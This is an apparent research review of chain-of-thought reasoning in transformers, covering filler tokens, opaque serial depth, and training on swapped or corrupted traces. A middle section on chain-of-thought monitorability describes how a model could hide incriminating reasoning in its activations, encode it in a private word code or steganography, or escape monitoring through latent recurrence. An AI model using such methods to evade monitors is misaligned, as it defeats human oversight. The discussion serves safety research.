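Filler tokens, such as repeated dots, are the same whatever the model has computed, so it can't get an intermediate result by reading them back. Each dot lets the model do more computation in parallel, but doesn't increase the number of layers that computation can pass through.

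*Pause Tokens Strictly Increase the Expressivity of Constant-Depth Transformers* (2025) proves that filler tokens increase what a transformer can compute. With polynomially many of them, it can solve everything in AC⁰ at fixed precision and everything in TC⁰ at slowly growing precision, but nothing beyond those classes. *Exact Expressive Power of Transformers with Padding* (2025) also reaches the TC⁰ result, and *Revisiting Padded Transformer Expressivity* (2026) finds that the same limits hold across different types of attention and model widths.

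Filler should therefore help with problems that split into many small, independent pieces. To find three numbers in a list of 100 that add up to zero, a model could check all 161,700 combinations in parallel and then combine the results. Each check is short, but doing them all takes room, which the filler dots can provide. The dots can't replace the missing rounds on a long enough card problem.

In the earlier notation, $a_F - a_0$ can be positive on the search problem, while any accuracy above the ceiling on the card problem must come from $a_T - a_F$. He and colleagues note that earlier experiments reproduced some gains with filler. The theory allows such gains but doesn't predict that an ordinary model will have learned to use the dots.

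### When the working has to pass through the text

Korbak, Balesni and colleagues (2025), in *Chain of Thought Monitorability*, apply this reasoning to the oversight of AI systems. When a task needs more sequential steps than a transformer's layers allow, the model has to store intermediate results in the text, because that is the only place its lower layers can read them. The trace must therefore contain some of the information the model uses.

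Korbak and colleagues distinguish this necessity to think out loud from a propensity to do so. Models often write out working that they could have done without writing it down, and a monitor can use that text. Further training could remove the propensity but not the necessity, although it can change how a model writes the working it needs.

The argument applies only to computation that the model can't complete between one token and the next, so the trace can still omit an influence like the colleague's guess of 96. Korbak and colleagues accept that a trace could contain only innocent-looking reasoning while the incriminating reasoning stays in the model's activations.

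In *Quantifying the Necessity of Chain of Thought through Opaque Serial Depth*, Brown-Cohen, Lindner and Shah (2026) give a way to measure how much a model can compute between one token and the next. They represent the model as a circuit of basic operations, such as adding or multiplying two numbers, and mark the points that a person can interpret, which are normally the tokens. Opaque serial depth is the length of the longest path between marked points in the shallowest circuit of reasonable size that computes the same function. Adding four numbers counts as two steps, because a circuit can add them in pairs and then add the two sums. In general, adding $n$ numbers takes about $\log_2 n$ steps.

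Finding the shallowest circuit is impractical, so the researchers calculated an upper bound on its depth from a circuit known to compute the right function. They did this by hand for Google's open Gemma 3 models at their maximum input lengths.

| Model | Layers | Opaque serial depth, at most |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 1B | 26 | 4,490 |
| Gemma 3 4B | 34 | 6,206 |
| Gemma 3 12B | 48 | 8,754 |
| Gemma 3 27B | 62 | 11,662 |

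The bound of 11,662 for the largest model is a number of single arithmetic operations per token, nearly 190 for each layer, not a number of reasoning steps. The bound grows very little with the length of the text. For the 1B model, it is $4370 + 8\log_2 T$ for $T$ tokens, so going from 1,024 tokens to 32,768 adds only 40 operations.

Brown-Cohen and colleagues also measured a mixture-of-experts model, which sends each token through a few of its many sub-networks. Their automatic calculator, which overestimates the hand-calculated bounds by about 28%, put the model's depth at 4,096, compared with 11,268 for the similarly sized Gemma 3 12B. They take this as a sign that mixture-of-experts designs are shallower, but their test model had only 28 layers and Gemma has 48, which explains a good part of the difference.

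Replacing the written tokens would change the depth figures far more. Some experimental models feed the top layer's output back into the bottom layer without turning it into a word. If nobody can interpret that output, each step adds the depth of a full pass, so 1,000 steps in a model like Gemma 3 27B would give a depth of more than 11 million. The necessity argument would then barely apply, because the model could do very long calculations without writing anything.

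So far, models that reason in text remain much shallower than that. Sheffield, Westover and colleagues (2026) found in *An Operationalization of Opaque Serial Depth* that none with open weights had a depth above 17,000, on a slightly different count, and that depth had grown only slowly over recent years. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra is harder to judge. Its traces are substantially harder to monitor than those of earlier OpenAI models, and some reporting suggests that it runs its layers in a loop. OpenAI's chief scientist has said that its depth is within a factor of two of GPT-4's. Sheffield and colleagues think it could still be two or three times as deep as its predecessor, but they don't know whether depth made its traces harder to monitor.

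Nobody has a comparable figure for the depth that a given mathematics problem requires, so a researcher can't compare it with 11,662 and conclude that the trace was necessary. The measure also assumes that tokens are readable, so a trace that becomes garbled during training leaves the model's depth unchanged under Sheffield and colleagues' definition.

### Whether the text means what it says

The card problem has only 120 possible rows, and Gemma 3 has a vocabulary of 262,144 tokens, so a model could use a different word for each row, such as "therefore" for 2 1 3 4 5 and "consider" for 1 3 4 5 2. Its answers could all be correct and would depend on every word of the trace, but a person reading the trace would learn nothing about the cards. The theorems would still hold, because they apply to tokens whatever their English meanings.

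Levy, Elyoseph and colleagues (2025), in *State over Tokens*, distinguish two views of such a trace. "Reasoning text" is the trace as a person reads it in English, and "reasoning tokens" are the same symbols as the model uses them. Each forward pass starts afresh, so the tokens carry the state of the computation from one pass to the next, much as a program might save its variables to a file. Levy and colleagues argue that researchers should interpret traces as externalised state rather than by their English meaning.

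A private code could also be much harder to notice than a string of stray words. Brown-Cohen and colleagues cite work showing that transformers can support undetectable steganography, which hides a message in ordinary-looking text. They expect that fine-tuning would eventually teach a model to hide its reasoning this way.

But a model that can use a code won't necessarily develop one. Korbak and colleagues, like Brown-Cohen and colleagues, reply that pre-training gives models a strong "natural language prior". To predict human writing, a model has to learn what words usually mean and what tends to follow from them. When reinforcement learning begins, the model can already use "carry the 1" in the ordinary way, but it would have to develop a private code from scratch. The easiest way for it to store a result in text is therefore to write it as a person would.

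This is a good reason to expect the words in a trace to have their ordinary meaning at the start of reasoning training, but a weaker reason to expect it later. An outcome reward strengthens any trace that leads to a right answer, including one whose words have drifted from their usual meaning, and DeepSeek-R1-Zero's traces were already hard to read. Brown-Cohen and colleagues think that pre-training still shapes current traces more than reasoning training does, and that much more reinforcement learning could change this. The relative influence of the two has to be measured, since it can't be derived from the theorems.

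Brown-Cohen and colleagues describe a test in which the experimenter paraphrases the trace and lets the model continue from it. A model that relies on the ordinary meaning should do as well as before, whereas changing "therefore" to "hence" would break the card code. Unfamiliar wording can also lower accuracy on its own, so in one version the experimenter first trains the model lightly on both original and paraphrased traces. A model that passes could still be using a code that survives rewording, such as one based on the order of the points.

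Even when every statement in a trace has its ordinary meaning, a reader may not be able to tell how the model used it. *Legibility is Not Interpretability* (Du, Hoyle and colleagues, 2026) measured how much each step in a trace changed the chance of reaching the model's final answer, by restarting the model 50 times from each point. In one geometry problem, two steps both began with "Alternatively" and suggested looking for an error, but one made no difference and the other raised the chance from about 52% to 94%. Language models acting as judges identified the influential steps better than a simple baseline did, but fell far short of the best score possible given the noise in the measurements.

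If a task needs more serial steps than a model can perform in one pass, exceeding the accuracy ceiling of a single pass requires intermediate text whose content the model can use. People can probably read this text too, as long as the model keeps the writing habits it learned in pre-training, but no theorem guarantees it. Even a readable trace may be unfaithful, because it can omit influences on the answer that the model never had to write down.

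## What happens when models are trained on wrong or irrelevant reasoning

A reasoning trace might help a model even if a person wouldn't accept it as correct reasoning. Researchers can test this by training one model on correct traces and another on traces that are wrong or belong to a different problem, while keeping the right final answers in both training sets. If both models improve equally over one trained without traces, the improvement can't depend on the traces being valid.

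### Maze solvers that learned from other mazes' traces

Valmeekam, Palod and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Semantics*, trained small transformers (about 380 million parameters) to find a path between two cells of a 30 × 30 grid in which some cells are walls. The answer is a list of moves. It is correct if every move is legal and the last one reaches the goal, even if a shorter path exists. The models were trained from random weights on mazes alone, so the researchers knew all of the training data.

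The traces came from A*, a standard search algorithm. A* keeps an open list of cells it has found but not explored, and a closed list of cells it has finished with. At each step it picks the open cell $n$ with the lowest value of

$$f(n) = g(n) + h(n)$$

where $g(n)$ is the number of moves from the start and $h(n)$ is the distance to the goal if there were no walls. It closes that cell, adds the free neighbours to the open list, and stops when it closes the goal. Each line of a trace records one operation, the cell's coordinates and the two costs. With a start at (1, 3) and a goal at (2, 5), a trace could begin like this:

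```
create 1 3 c0 c3
close  1 3 c0 c3
create 1 4 c1 c2
create 2 3 c1 c2
close  1 4 c1 c2
```

Every line of a trace has one exact meaning, so a program can replay the search. The checker rejects a trace at the first illegal operation, such as exploring a wall or closing a cell that isn't on the open list. It also rejects the trace if the search never reaches the goal, or if it finds a different path from the one in the model's answer.

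Valmeekam and colleagues then made a second training set by pairing each maze and its correct path with a correct search trace from an unrelated maze. They did this for 500,000 examples of each of two kinds of maze. Wilson mazes have no loops, and Searchformer-style mazes, named after an earlier maze-solving model, have walls scattered at random. The table shows the percentage of 1,000 new mazes of each kind that the models solved, with one column for each training set. The figures in brackets show what percentage of those correct answers had a valid trace.

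| Test mazes | Wilson, solutions only | Wilson, correct traces | Wilson, swapped traces | Searchformer-style, correct traces | Searchformer-style, swapped traces |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wilson | 10.0 | 79.9 (97.7) | 83.3 (0) | 40.8 (89.0) | 45.8 (0) |
| Kruskal (no loops) | 6.9 | 83.2 (97.2) | 85.0 (0) | 44.6 (93.0) | 51.0 (0) |
| Depth-first (no loops) | 0.0 | 54.0 (92.0) | 52.6 (0) | 19.9 (85.4) | 29.0 (0) |
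| Drunkard's walk (caves) | 0.1 | 0.0 | 11.7 (0) | 62.1 (85.2) | 95.4 (0) |
| Searchformer-style | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.2 (0) | 56.2 (81.1) | 89.1 (0) |

On Wilson mazes, training on swapped traces, which record the search of a different maze, raised accuracy from 10.0% to 83.3%, slightly more than training on correct traces did. A search of a different maze can't be a true account of how the model solved this one, so in at least one setting, a model gained accuracy from traces that were neither valid nor faithful.

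The swapped model's lead is much larger on Searchformer-style mazes, at 89.1% against 56.2%. It remained ahead when the researchers retrained both models from new random weights (86.8% against 64.9%). One likely reason is that a model searching the actual maze can lose track of its search, while the swapped model only has to write something that resembles its training traces, which is equally easy for every maze. Across the five test sets, 31% of the correct-trace model's responses contained text that the checker couldn't parse, compared with 4% for the swapped model. Models trained on correct traces also often kept writing until they reached the 32,000-token limit without giving a correct answer.

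Training on correct traces didn't teach the models a general form of A* either. Valmeekam and colleagues separately trained a model on Wilson mazes whose searches took 1,000 to 3,500 tokens. It solved 67.8% of new mazes in that range, but only 16.2% of mazes that needed 4,000 to 4,500 tokens. The share of its correct answers that had valid traces also fell, from 87.9% to 51.8%. A model trained on Wilson mazes solved just 5 of 100 grids with open space between the start and the goal, where A* needs almost no search.

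The checker can't establish whether a valid trace is faithful, because the model could write a perfect A* search and still find its path some other way. In about 8% of the Wilson model's responses, the search was legal throughout but the model gave a different path as its answer, which may be a sign that this happens.

### Reinforcement learning can raise accuracy while validity falls

Valmeekam and colleagues then trained these models further with an outcome reward for correct paths, using the algorithm DeepSeek used for R1. For the model trained on correct traces of Searchformer-style mazes, accuracy on those mazes rose from 56.2% to 89.1%, while the share of correct answers with a valid trace fell from 81.1% to 43.4%.

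Before this stage, the model gave a correct path with a valid trace on 45.6% of the mazes (81.1% of the 56.2% it solved). After it, that share was 38.7%, while the share with a correct path but an invalid trace had risen from 10.6% to 50.4%. This rise accounts for more than the whole 33-point improvement in accuracy.

Validity didn't always drop. The model trained on correct traces of Wilson mazes improved in accuracy from 79.9% to 89.6%, while its validity stayed at about 97% to 98%. The model trained on swapped Wilson traces reached 99.5% accuracy and still never wrote a valid trace. In a smaller experiment, where three-quarters of the training traces were swapped, accuracy rose from 60.0% to 91.2% while validity fell from 30.3% to 13.2%. An outcome reward seems to preserve validity in some cases and reduce it in others, as one would expect, since the reward doesn't depend on validity.

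The checker is strict, though, which affects how to interpret the fall to 43.4%. A single bad line makes a trace of thousands of tokens invalid. Over the five test sets, the error that grew most was closing a cell that wasn't on the open list. It was the first error in 18% of the Searchformer-style model's responses before reinforcement learning and 40% after it. A model can make this error by leaving out the line that added the cell. It may have learned a shorthand that omits unnecessary bookkeeping, in which case the trace could still contain most of a useful search. The checker would mark that trace invalid, just as it would a search of the wrong maze.

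### The same test on school mathematics

Puduppully and colleagues, who include two of the maze researchers, trained models on swapped traces for the computer-generated word problems described earlier. One problem gives four facts, in this order:

- A manatee has as many salivary glands as a salt marsh has manatees.
- A manatee has 18 ilea (an ileum is part of the intestine).
- An estuary has 2 walruses.
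- A salt marsh has 3 more manatees than a manatee has ilea.

The question is how many organs a salt marsh has. All arithmetic keeps only the remainder after division by 23, so 21 + 18 gives 16. The correct trace names each quantity with a letter, starting with "Define Manatee's Ileum as w; so w = 18", and continues as follows:

| Quantity | Name | Calculation | Value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ilea per manatee | w | given | 18 |
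| Manatees per salt marsh | A | 3 + w | 21 |
| Salivary glands per manatee | Q | A | 21 |
| Organs per manatee | m | Q + w | 16 |
| Organs per salt marsh | z | A × m | 14 |

This problem takes five operations and doesn't use the walruses. The researchers trained models with 124 million parameters from scratch on problems of up to 15 operations and tested them on problems of up to 23.

Puduppully and colleagues also scrambled traces. They shuffled the tokens in the first part of each trace and left the remaining sentences unchanged. Scrambling 30% of the manatee trace, for example, would jumble its first two sentences. The table shows the percentage of correct answers by problem length.

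| Training traces | 4 operations | 7 | 10 | 15 | 20 | 23 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct | 100.0 | 100.0 | 100.0 | 98.8 | 83.3 | 58.0 |
| 10% of sentences shuffled | 100.0 | 100.0 | 99.5 | 98.5 | 83.9 | 60.1 |
| 30% shuffled | 100.0 | 100.0 | 95.4 | 74.9 | 43.5 | 27.8 |
| 50% shuffled | 98.6 | 96.2 | 90.7 | 42.9 | 18.4 | 15.0 |
| 100% shuffled | 89.5 | 53.0 | 12.9 | 4.8 | 1.8 | 1.2 |
| None | 100.0 | 94.4 | 58.2 | 24.7 | 18.0 | 17.7 |
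| Swapped | 100.0 | 82.3 | 36.6 | 19.9 | 16.5 | 17.4 |

A model that always answered 0 would score about 15%, because any product with a zero in it is zero. The swapped and no-trace models are therefore close to guessing on the longest problems.

Swapped traces never helped here. The swapped model, which writes about the wrong problem every time, answered 82% of problems within the training range correctly. Most of those problems were short, and a model with no trace scored 88%. At ten operations, the swapped traces lowered accuracy by more than 20 points. Choosing traces with the same number of operations as the problem made almost no difference.

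Shuffled traces gave a different result. With 30% of sentences shuffled, the model scored 74.9% at 15 operations, 50 points above the model without traces, even though no trace from any of the shuffled-trace models passed the checker. An invalid trace can therefore still be useful. However, the scrambled block still contains the right names and values, and the model seems to use them. In one example, the first readable sentence after the block sets a quantity equal to B, with the value 13, and B is defined somewhere in the scrambled text. The checker rejects both shuffled and swapped traces, but only the shuffled one carries information about the problem.

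Even the model trained only on correct traces sometimes wrote invalid ones. At 15 operations, 0.5% of its correct answers came with an invalid trace, and at 23 operations, 31.6% did (750 of 2,376). Just over half of those 750 traces had no grammar or arithmetic faults, so a reader would have to compare each step with the problem to catch the error.

The researchers' counts suggest that the model's answers depended on its traces, though the 31.6% could suggest otherwise. At 23 operations, 94% of valid traces led to a correct answer, compared with 32% of invalid ones. In 377 of the 750 invalid traces with correct answers, a step used the wrong quantity. In 353 of these, the mistake was harmless because the wrong quantity happened to have the same value as the right one or the model later multiplied the result by zero. This would be expected if the model computed its answers through the trace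 and was sometimes lucky. The checker rejected another trace for writing a capital U where the model had defined a lower-case u, although the step used the right value.

Some of these invalid traces may also be faithful reports of a bad derivation. Puduppully and colleagues say that they measured validity, and that an invalid trace doesn't rule out useful reasoning inside the model.

### Why swapped traces helped with mazes but not with mathematics

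Different baselines explain part of the difference. The maze model without traces scored 10.0%, so almost anything that helped it learn could produce a large gain. The mathematics model without traces had already mastered the short problems, so traces of any kind could improve accuracy on them only slightly.

The low maze baseline doesn't mean that a model needs a trace to solve mazes. Valmeekam and colleagues also fine-tuned Qwen3-8B, a pretrained open model, on 50,000 Wilson mazes:

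| Training data for Qwen3-8B | Wilson | Depth-first | Drunkard's walk | Searchformer-style |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Solutions only | 99.7 | 78.2 | 61.5 | 0.2 |
| Correct traces | 100.0 | 99.3 | 53.4 | 6.0 |
| Swapped traces | 98.0 | 76.6 | 38.1 | 0.7 |

The researchers consider these results broadly consistent with those for the small models, because fine-tuning on swapped traces raised Qwen3-8B's accuracy from 1.3% to 98.0%. But fine-tuning on solutions alone raised it to 99.7%, so the swapped traces didn't help, and they lowered accuracy by 23 points on the Drunkard's walk mazes. Correct traces raised accuracy by 21 points on the depth-first mazes. Valmeekam and colleagues suggest that Qwen may have seen maze problems during pre-training and only needed to learn the answer format.

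So the small model without traces probably failed to learn a method that a transformer can carry out. Training on swapped traces could help a model learn one, because each trace is still a correct search of a 30 × 30 grid, and learning to predict it gives the model practice with which cells are neighbours and how far apart cells are. The trace also adds thousands of tokens, which give the model room for parallel computation, as filler tokens do. Comparing the three training sets can't separate these two effects. An experimenter could separate them by training one model with a row of dots in place of the trace, and another that learns to predict swapped traces but can't read them when it answers.

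Puduppully and colleagues propose the other part of the explanation, which is problem length. The unfamiliar mazes have a different layout on the same size of grid, but harder mathematics problems need more operations, many of them in sequence. A swapped trace can't hold the intermediate results because it has nothing to do with the problem. This fits the table, where swapped traces do no harm at four operations and the model is almost guessing at 15.

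The form of the answer probably matters too. A maze path is a list of moves, and the model generates each move with the earlier ones as input, so writing the answer itself provides some serial steps. The mathematics answer is a single number, so the model can write intermediate results only in the trace.

Running a model trained on swapped traces on much larger mazes would directly test the length explanation. If the explanation is right, the model should lose its advantage there. Valmeekam and colleagues report results on longer maze searches only for a model trained on correct traces.

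Kambhampati, Valmeekam and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, draw a broader conclusion from the maze results. They argue that traces may help because of a consistent pattern in the training data, and that their meaning to a human reader isn't what makes them useful. They cite an experiment in which Valmeekam and colleagues varied the share of swapped traces. Accuracy was high when none or all were swapped, and dipped in between.

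Another possible explanation for the dip is that a model trained on a mix of correct and swapped traces can't reliably learn whether to use them. A model can learn to rely on traces that are always correct, or to ignore traces that are always swapped. If this explanation is right, consistency helps because it lets the model learn whether the content is useful, so the dip doesn't show that content is irrelevant.

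Kambhampati and colleagues also suggest, more speculatively, that a trace works as an addition to the prompt. For a task $T$, the model learns to produce some text $PA$ such that

$$P(\text{model solves } T \text{ given } T + PA) > P(\text{model solves } T \text{ given } T \text{ alone})$$

Under this proposal, the text doesn't have to make sense to a person. Some nonsense strings are known to override models' safety training, so meaningless text can have strong effects. But every trace that improves accuracy satisfies this inequality, including a valid and faithful one. The proposal allows for useful nonsense but doesn't predict when nonsense will work, and nonsense did not work in the mathematics study.

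### Pretrained models and longer demonstrations

The maze and mathematics models are tiny and were trained on text that has little in common with ordinary language. A pretrained model already encodes what words and numbers usually mean, so training on bad traces may affect it differently.

Bhambri, Biswas and Kambhampati (2025), in *Interpretable Traces, Unexpected Outcomes*, fine-tuned small pretrained models to answer questions about a passage. Each correct reasoning trace named the type of question, then quoted the fact that answers it. The incorrect traces gave the wrong type and a wrong fact but were still paired with the right answer. The table shows the percentage of questions each model answered correctly after training.

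| Dataset and model | No trace | Correct traces | Incorrect traces |
|---|---|---|---|
| CoTemp (overlapping events), Qwen3-1.7B | 60.3 | 52.9 | 63.9 |
| CoTemp, Llama-3.2-1B | 44.7 | 39.6 | 45.6 |
| CoTemp, Llama-3.1-8B | 82.9 | 82.0 | 79.3 |
| MARCO (web searches), Qwen3-1.7B | 3.4 | 26.3 | 20.3 |
| MARCO, Llama-3.2-1B | 33.4 | 33.7 | 28.9 |
| bAbI (simple stories), Qwen3-1.7B | 97.9 | 94.4 | 95.2 |
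| bAbI, Llama-3.2-1B | 96.5 | 94.4 | 86.2 |

Incorrect traces beat correct ones in three of the seven rows. But compared with the first column, only Qwen3-1.7B on MARCO gained much from traces of either kind, so there is hardly any accuracy gain to explain in the other six rows. Small gains are unsurprising when the trace consists of a label and a quotation, which a model can probably work out without writing anything.

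The "incorrect" traces also often contained the right fact. By the researchers' measure, the two smaller models trained on wrong facts still quoted the right fact for 57% and 74% of CoTemp questions. On MARCO, they did so more often than the models trained on correct facts. Some of the accuracy after "incorrect" training may therefore come from this correct information.

Bhambri and colleagues also trained models on DeepSeek-R1's long traces for the CoTemp questions, and asked 100 people to rate how easy different kinds of trace were to follow. R1's traces gave the highest accuracy for all but one of the models, but readers found them the hardest to understand. The short rule-built traces were the easiest to read and gave the lowest accuracy. So the traces that help a model most aren't always the easiest to follow, though R1's traces were also much longer, and they may have helped more because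 of their length.

Training on long demonstrations of mathematical reasoning is closer to how developers train reasoning models. In *LLMs Can Easily Learn to Reason from Demonstrations*, Li, Cao and colleagues (2025) trained Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct on 4,618 traces from a reasoning model, then repeated the training with altered versions of the traces. The scores are averages over four mathematics tests.

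| Training traces | Average score |
|---|---|
| None (the original model) | 56.7 |
| Correct | 66.3 |
| Ending in wrong answers | 63.1 |
| 50% of digits replaced at random | 64.2 |
| 70% of digits replaced | 62.0 |
| 100% of digits replaced | 2.7 |
| All steps shuffled | 56.1 |
| All steps deleted, leaving only the final written solution | 49.5 |
| All steps replaced by steps from other problems | 44.5 |

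Li and colleagues conclude that a trace's structure matters and the content of its individual steps has little effect. Training on traces that led to wrong answers lowered the score by only 3.2 points compared with training on correct traces. But correct traces raised the score by only 9.6 points, so using traces with wrong answers removed a third of the gain, and replacing 70% of the digits removed almost half.

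The collapse at 100% suggests why the model could tolerate so many random digits. When the researchers replace 70% of digits with random ones, the right digit still appears 37% of the time (30% untouched, plus a tenth of the other 70%), while each wrong digit appears only 7% of the time. A model that picks the most likely digit would still write correct arithmetic. At 100%, all ten digits are equally likely, so the model can't learn from them which one is right. So although the training traces were full of errors, those the model wrote in the tests may have been mostly right.

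The structural changes are stronger evidence against the idea that a trace only has to look like reasoning. After training on traces with two-thirds of the steps deleted, the model wrote nine times as much as the original and used words like "wait" 45 times as often, but its score fell to 53.5, below its score before training. Inserting steps from other problems, the change most similar to swapping traces, lowered the score even further. Shuffling or replacing steps also in effect changes their content, because a step that refers to an earlier result makes no sense if that result comes later or belongs to another problem. What Li and colleagues call structure therefore includes much of the logical connection that makes a derivation valid.

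The model in these experiments only imitates demonstrations, but developers usually follow that stage with reinforcement learning, which could repair the damage. Misra, Vinod and Dai (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning Unlearns Corrupted SFT Reasoning*, tested this on OLMo-2-1B, a small open model, using the school mathematics problems in GSM8K. They sorted the mistakes the model made in an early training run into six types, such as using the wrong operator or skipping a step. They then planted these mistakes in correct traces and carried each one through the rest of the calculation. They made 360 corrupted training sets, which varied in the type, position and share of mistakes and in whether the final answer was also wrong, and one correct set. They counted a problem as solved if either of two attempts was right.

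After training only to imitate reasoning traces, the model given correct traces scored 43.6%, while models given only corrupted traces averaged 13.8%. Reinforcement learning on the answers then raised all the models to about 60%. The worst of the 360 models finished less than two percentage points below the one that started from correct traces, and accuracy before reinforcement learning barely predicted accuracy after it.

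The model did even better when Misra and colleagues first trained it on just eight much simpler examples, which were one-line sums with wrong answers, such as 655 + 115 = 26. After reinforcement learning, it scored 69.3%, compared with 60.7% when it first imitated correct traces and 35.0% with no imitation stage. The researchers conclude that imitation teaches the form of a reasoned answer, and that reinforcement learning then finds reasoning that works.

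Part of the 34-point advantage over starting with no imitation may come from formatting. The model that skipped the imitation stage wrote badly formatted traces, and answers counted only if they followed an exact marker. The advantage also shrank to less than 10 points when the models had 32 attempts at each problem, so the model without imitation could solve most of the same problems in at least one attempt.

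This study shows that a model doesn't need correct demonstrations to become accurate. It doesn't show whether the accurate model's own traces are correct, because Misra and colleagues measured only the final answers. OLMo may have kept writing invalid traces, as the maze models trained on swapped traces did after reinforcement learning, or it may have gone back to doing the arithmetic properly, as the word "unlearns" in the title implies.

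## What models gain from meaningless text and from reasoning without text

The small maze models that learned from swapped traces may have gained partly from having thousands of extra tokens to process before answering. Experimenters can measure that effect, $a_F - a_0$ in the earlier notation, by giving a model filler such as a row of dots. Early tests on two ordinary language models, Claude 2 and GPT-3.5, including one by Lanham and colleagues in 2023, found no benefit from filler.

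### Training a model to use dots

Pfau, Merrill and Bowman (2024), in *Let's Think Dot by Dot*, asked whether a transformer could learn to use filler. They used a version of the earlier three-number search. Given a list of short digit strings, the model has to decide whether any three add up to zero in every position when only the last digit of each sum is kept. With A = 05, B = 75, C = 22 and D = 13, the answer is yes, because B, C and D add up to 10 in both positions. The trace for this problem lists the sum of each pair (70 for A and B, 27 for A and C, and so on) and names the third string whenever one brings the total to zero. The pair sums don't depend on each other, so a model could compute them all in parallel.

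Pfau and colleagues trained a four-layer model with 34 million parameters from scratch. Half of its training examples contained these traces and half had dots instead. On lists of 12 three-digit strings, the model got every test problem right with only dots before the answer. Models trained to answer immediately scored 66%, close to guessing, although they made five times as many passes through their training data. To check that the dots helped, the researchers froze all but the last attention layer of a trained model and gave it fewer dots. Accuracy rose steadily with the number of dots and reached 98% with 60% of the original dots.

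The model needed the right training examples to learn this. When it trained on dots alone, it did no better than a model without filler. Training on traces in which later steps depend on earlier results, as in most written reasoning, didn't teach it to use dots either. Pfau and colleagues concluded that the language models of the time were unlikely to benefit from filler, though their architecture didn't rule it out.

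A simpler task in the same study supplies all three numbers for the decomposition. The model has to find pairs of strings that add up to zero, but a code shifts all the digits, and only the last token of the question identifies the code. The trace writes out the original strings. The filler repeats shifted strings from the question with dots between them, so it adds nothing new about the problem. Accuracy was 78.7% with no intermediate text, 93.6% with filler and 95.1% with the trace:

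$$\underbrace{95.1 - 78.7}_{16.4} = \underbrace{(93.6 - 78.7)}_{14.9} + \underbrace{(95.1 - 93.6)}_{1.5}$$

On this task, extra processing alone accounts for 14.9 of the 16.4 points, or 91% of the gain. Each score is the best of five training runs, and the 78.7% comes from a separate model trained only on immediate answers, so the split isn't quite a comparison within one model. The task also suits filler unusually well. On He and colleagues' card problem, where filler left accuracy at the level of guessing, extra processing's share would be about zero by the same calculation. The 91% is therefore weak evidence about competition mathematics, where nobody knows how much of the work could run in parallel.

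### Recent models benefit without special training

Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, reported in 2025 that recent large models do better on mathematics with filler, without being trained to use it. Repeating the question also helped. *Reading Between the Dots* (Brauer, Mayrink Verdun and Marks, 2026) cites his result for Gemini 3 Pro on three-hop questions, which require a chain of three facts, each needed to look up the next. Accuracy rose from 18% to 34% with 300 counting tokens (1, 2, 3 and so on) before the answer. A large model presumably has enough layers to follow a chain of three facts, so the result is consistent with the theory that filler allows more parallel computation but adds no serial steps.

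Smaller models can also gain from meaningless text. *Expanding Computation Spaces of LLMs at Inference Time* (2025) reports that adding spaces, line breaks, full stops and similar tokens improved accuracy on multiple-choice questions by up to 12.4 percentage points, the best result from many combinations of model, token and quantity. Adding more than 64 padding tokens severely lowered accuracy in three of the four models.

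Baherwani, Goldstein and Panda (2026), in *Not All LLM Reasoning is Visible in the Chain-of-Thought*, tested 13 large models on three artificial tasks, with 1,000 problems each: multiplying four-digit numbers, evaluating expressions with five to seven nested operations, and counting the variables in a piece of code. The researchers used 17 kinds of filler, such as dots, digits of pi and lists of animals, and kept each kind the same for every problem. Where the software allowed it, they inserted the filler after the question and then wrote "Answer:" themselves, so the model had no space to reason in words.

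Many of the models improved, by up to 13 points. The table gives the percentage of correct answers for some of them, with and without counting from 1 to 100. It omits the variable-counting task because most of the models had already nearly mastered it.

| Model | Nested arithmetic, no filler | Nested arithmetic, filler | Multiplication, no filler | Multiplication, filler |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 45.8 | 57.0 | 71.8 | 81.8 |
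| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 31.5 | 40.2 | 61.0 | 65.8 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 51.0 | 61.7 | 96.0 | 97.0 |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 34.5 | 32.7 | 70.6 | 77.9 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 13.6 | 14.1 | 77.0 | 82.7 |
| GLM-5 | 11.9 | 13.4 | 42.2 | 39.2 |
| Qwen3-235B | 11.0 | 9.7 | 69.6 | 69.2 |

Claude Opus 4.6 appeared to gain far more, rising from 61.7% to 91.7% on nested arithmetic, but this gain is hard to trust. The researchers couldn't write the start of the answer because the model's software didn't support it, and the model often reasoned in words despite instructions not to. They discarded those responses, which probably left them with the easier problems. Results from Opus 4.5 suggest how large this effect could be. When it was free to reason, it did so in 61% of responses and scored 67.4% on the rest, about 22 points above its 45.8% baseline. With "Answer:" already in place, it almost never reasoned in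 words and scored 57% to 58%, about 12 points above the baseline.

The kind of filler also affects accuracy, sometimes for reasons other than computation. Qwen3.5-397B got 90.6% of the multiplications right with no filler, 92.1% after a list of Fibonacci numbers and 0% after a list of animals. The animal names caused it to write very long outputs instead of using the short answer format.

Baherwani and colleagues state that the gains from filler are small compared with those from written reasoning on the same problems. They don't report accuracy with a written trace, so the decomposition can't be applied to their models. In another test, filler also helped models follow a hidden rule that they had to check without writing anything down.

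The researchers then tried to train Qwen3-235B to use filler better. Reinforcement learning on multiplication raised its accuracy without filler from 42.0% to 66.5%. But in a later, larger test with worked examples in the prompt, it scored 73.6% with filler and 73.2% without, a difference that chance could easily explain. Training it to imitate filler sequences from Opus 4.5 also produced no benefit. This is only one model, but the result fits Pfau and colleagues' finding that using filler is hard to learn. Rewarding a model for correct answers doesn't readily teach it to use text purely as extra processing time.

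### Filler with no access to the question

A model can gain from filler without using it to work on the problem. Baherwani and colleagues tested Qwen3-235B, which got 57.3% of the multiplications right with neither filler nor worked examples, and 60.9% with counting filler. When they blocked the filler tokens from attending to anything before them, including the question, the model still scored 60.7%. The activations at the blocked filler positions couldn't have contained any part of the calculation, because no information about the numbers to be multiplied could reach them.

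The gain is only 3.6 points, but a separate run gave a similar result: 41.8% with no filler, 47.2% with ordinary filler and 48.8% with blocked filler. Baherwani and colleagues suggest that the extra tokens may change how the model distributes its attention, or that the position of the answer matters. So $a_F - a_0$ can include effects unrelated to extra computation on the problem.

Moving the filler before the question is a weaker test of whether models use it to compute. Opus 4.5 gained 8.9 points on multiplication when the word "pause" was repeated after the question, but only 1.6 points when the same text came before it. Brauer and colleagues found no benefit from filler before the question in the models they studied. These results are expected if the models use filler to compute, because the computation at each token can't use text that comes later. But moving the filler also changes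 the distance between the question and the answer, so a positional effect could produce the same result.

### Decoding what the model computes at filler positions

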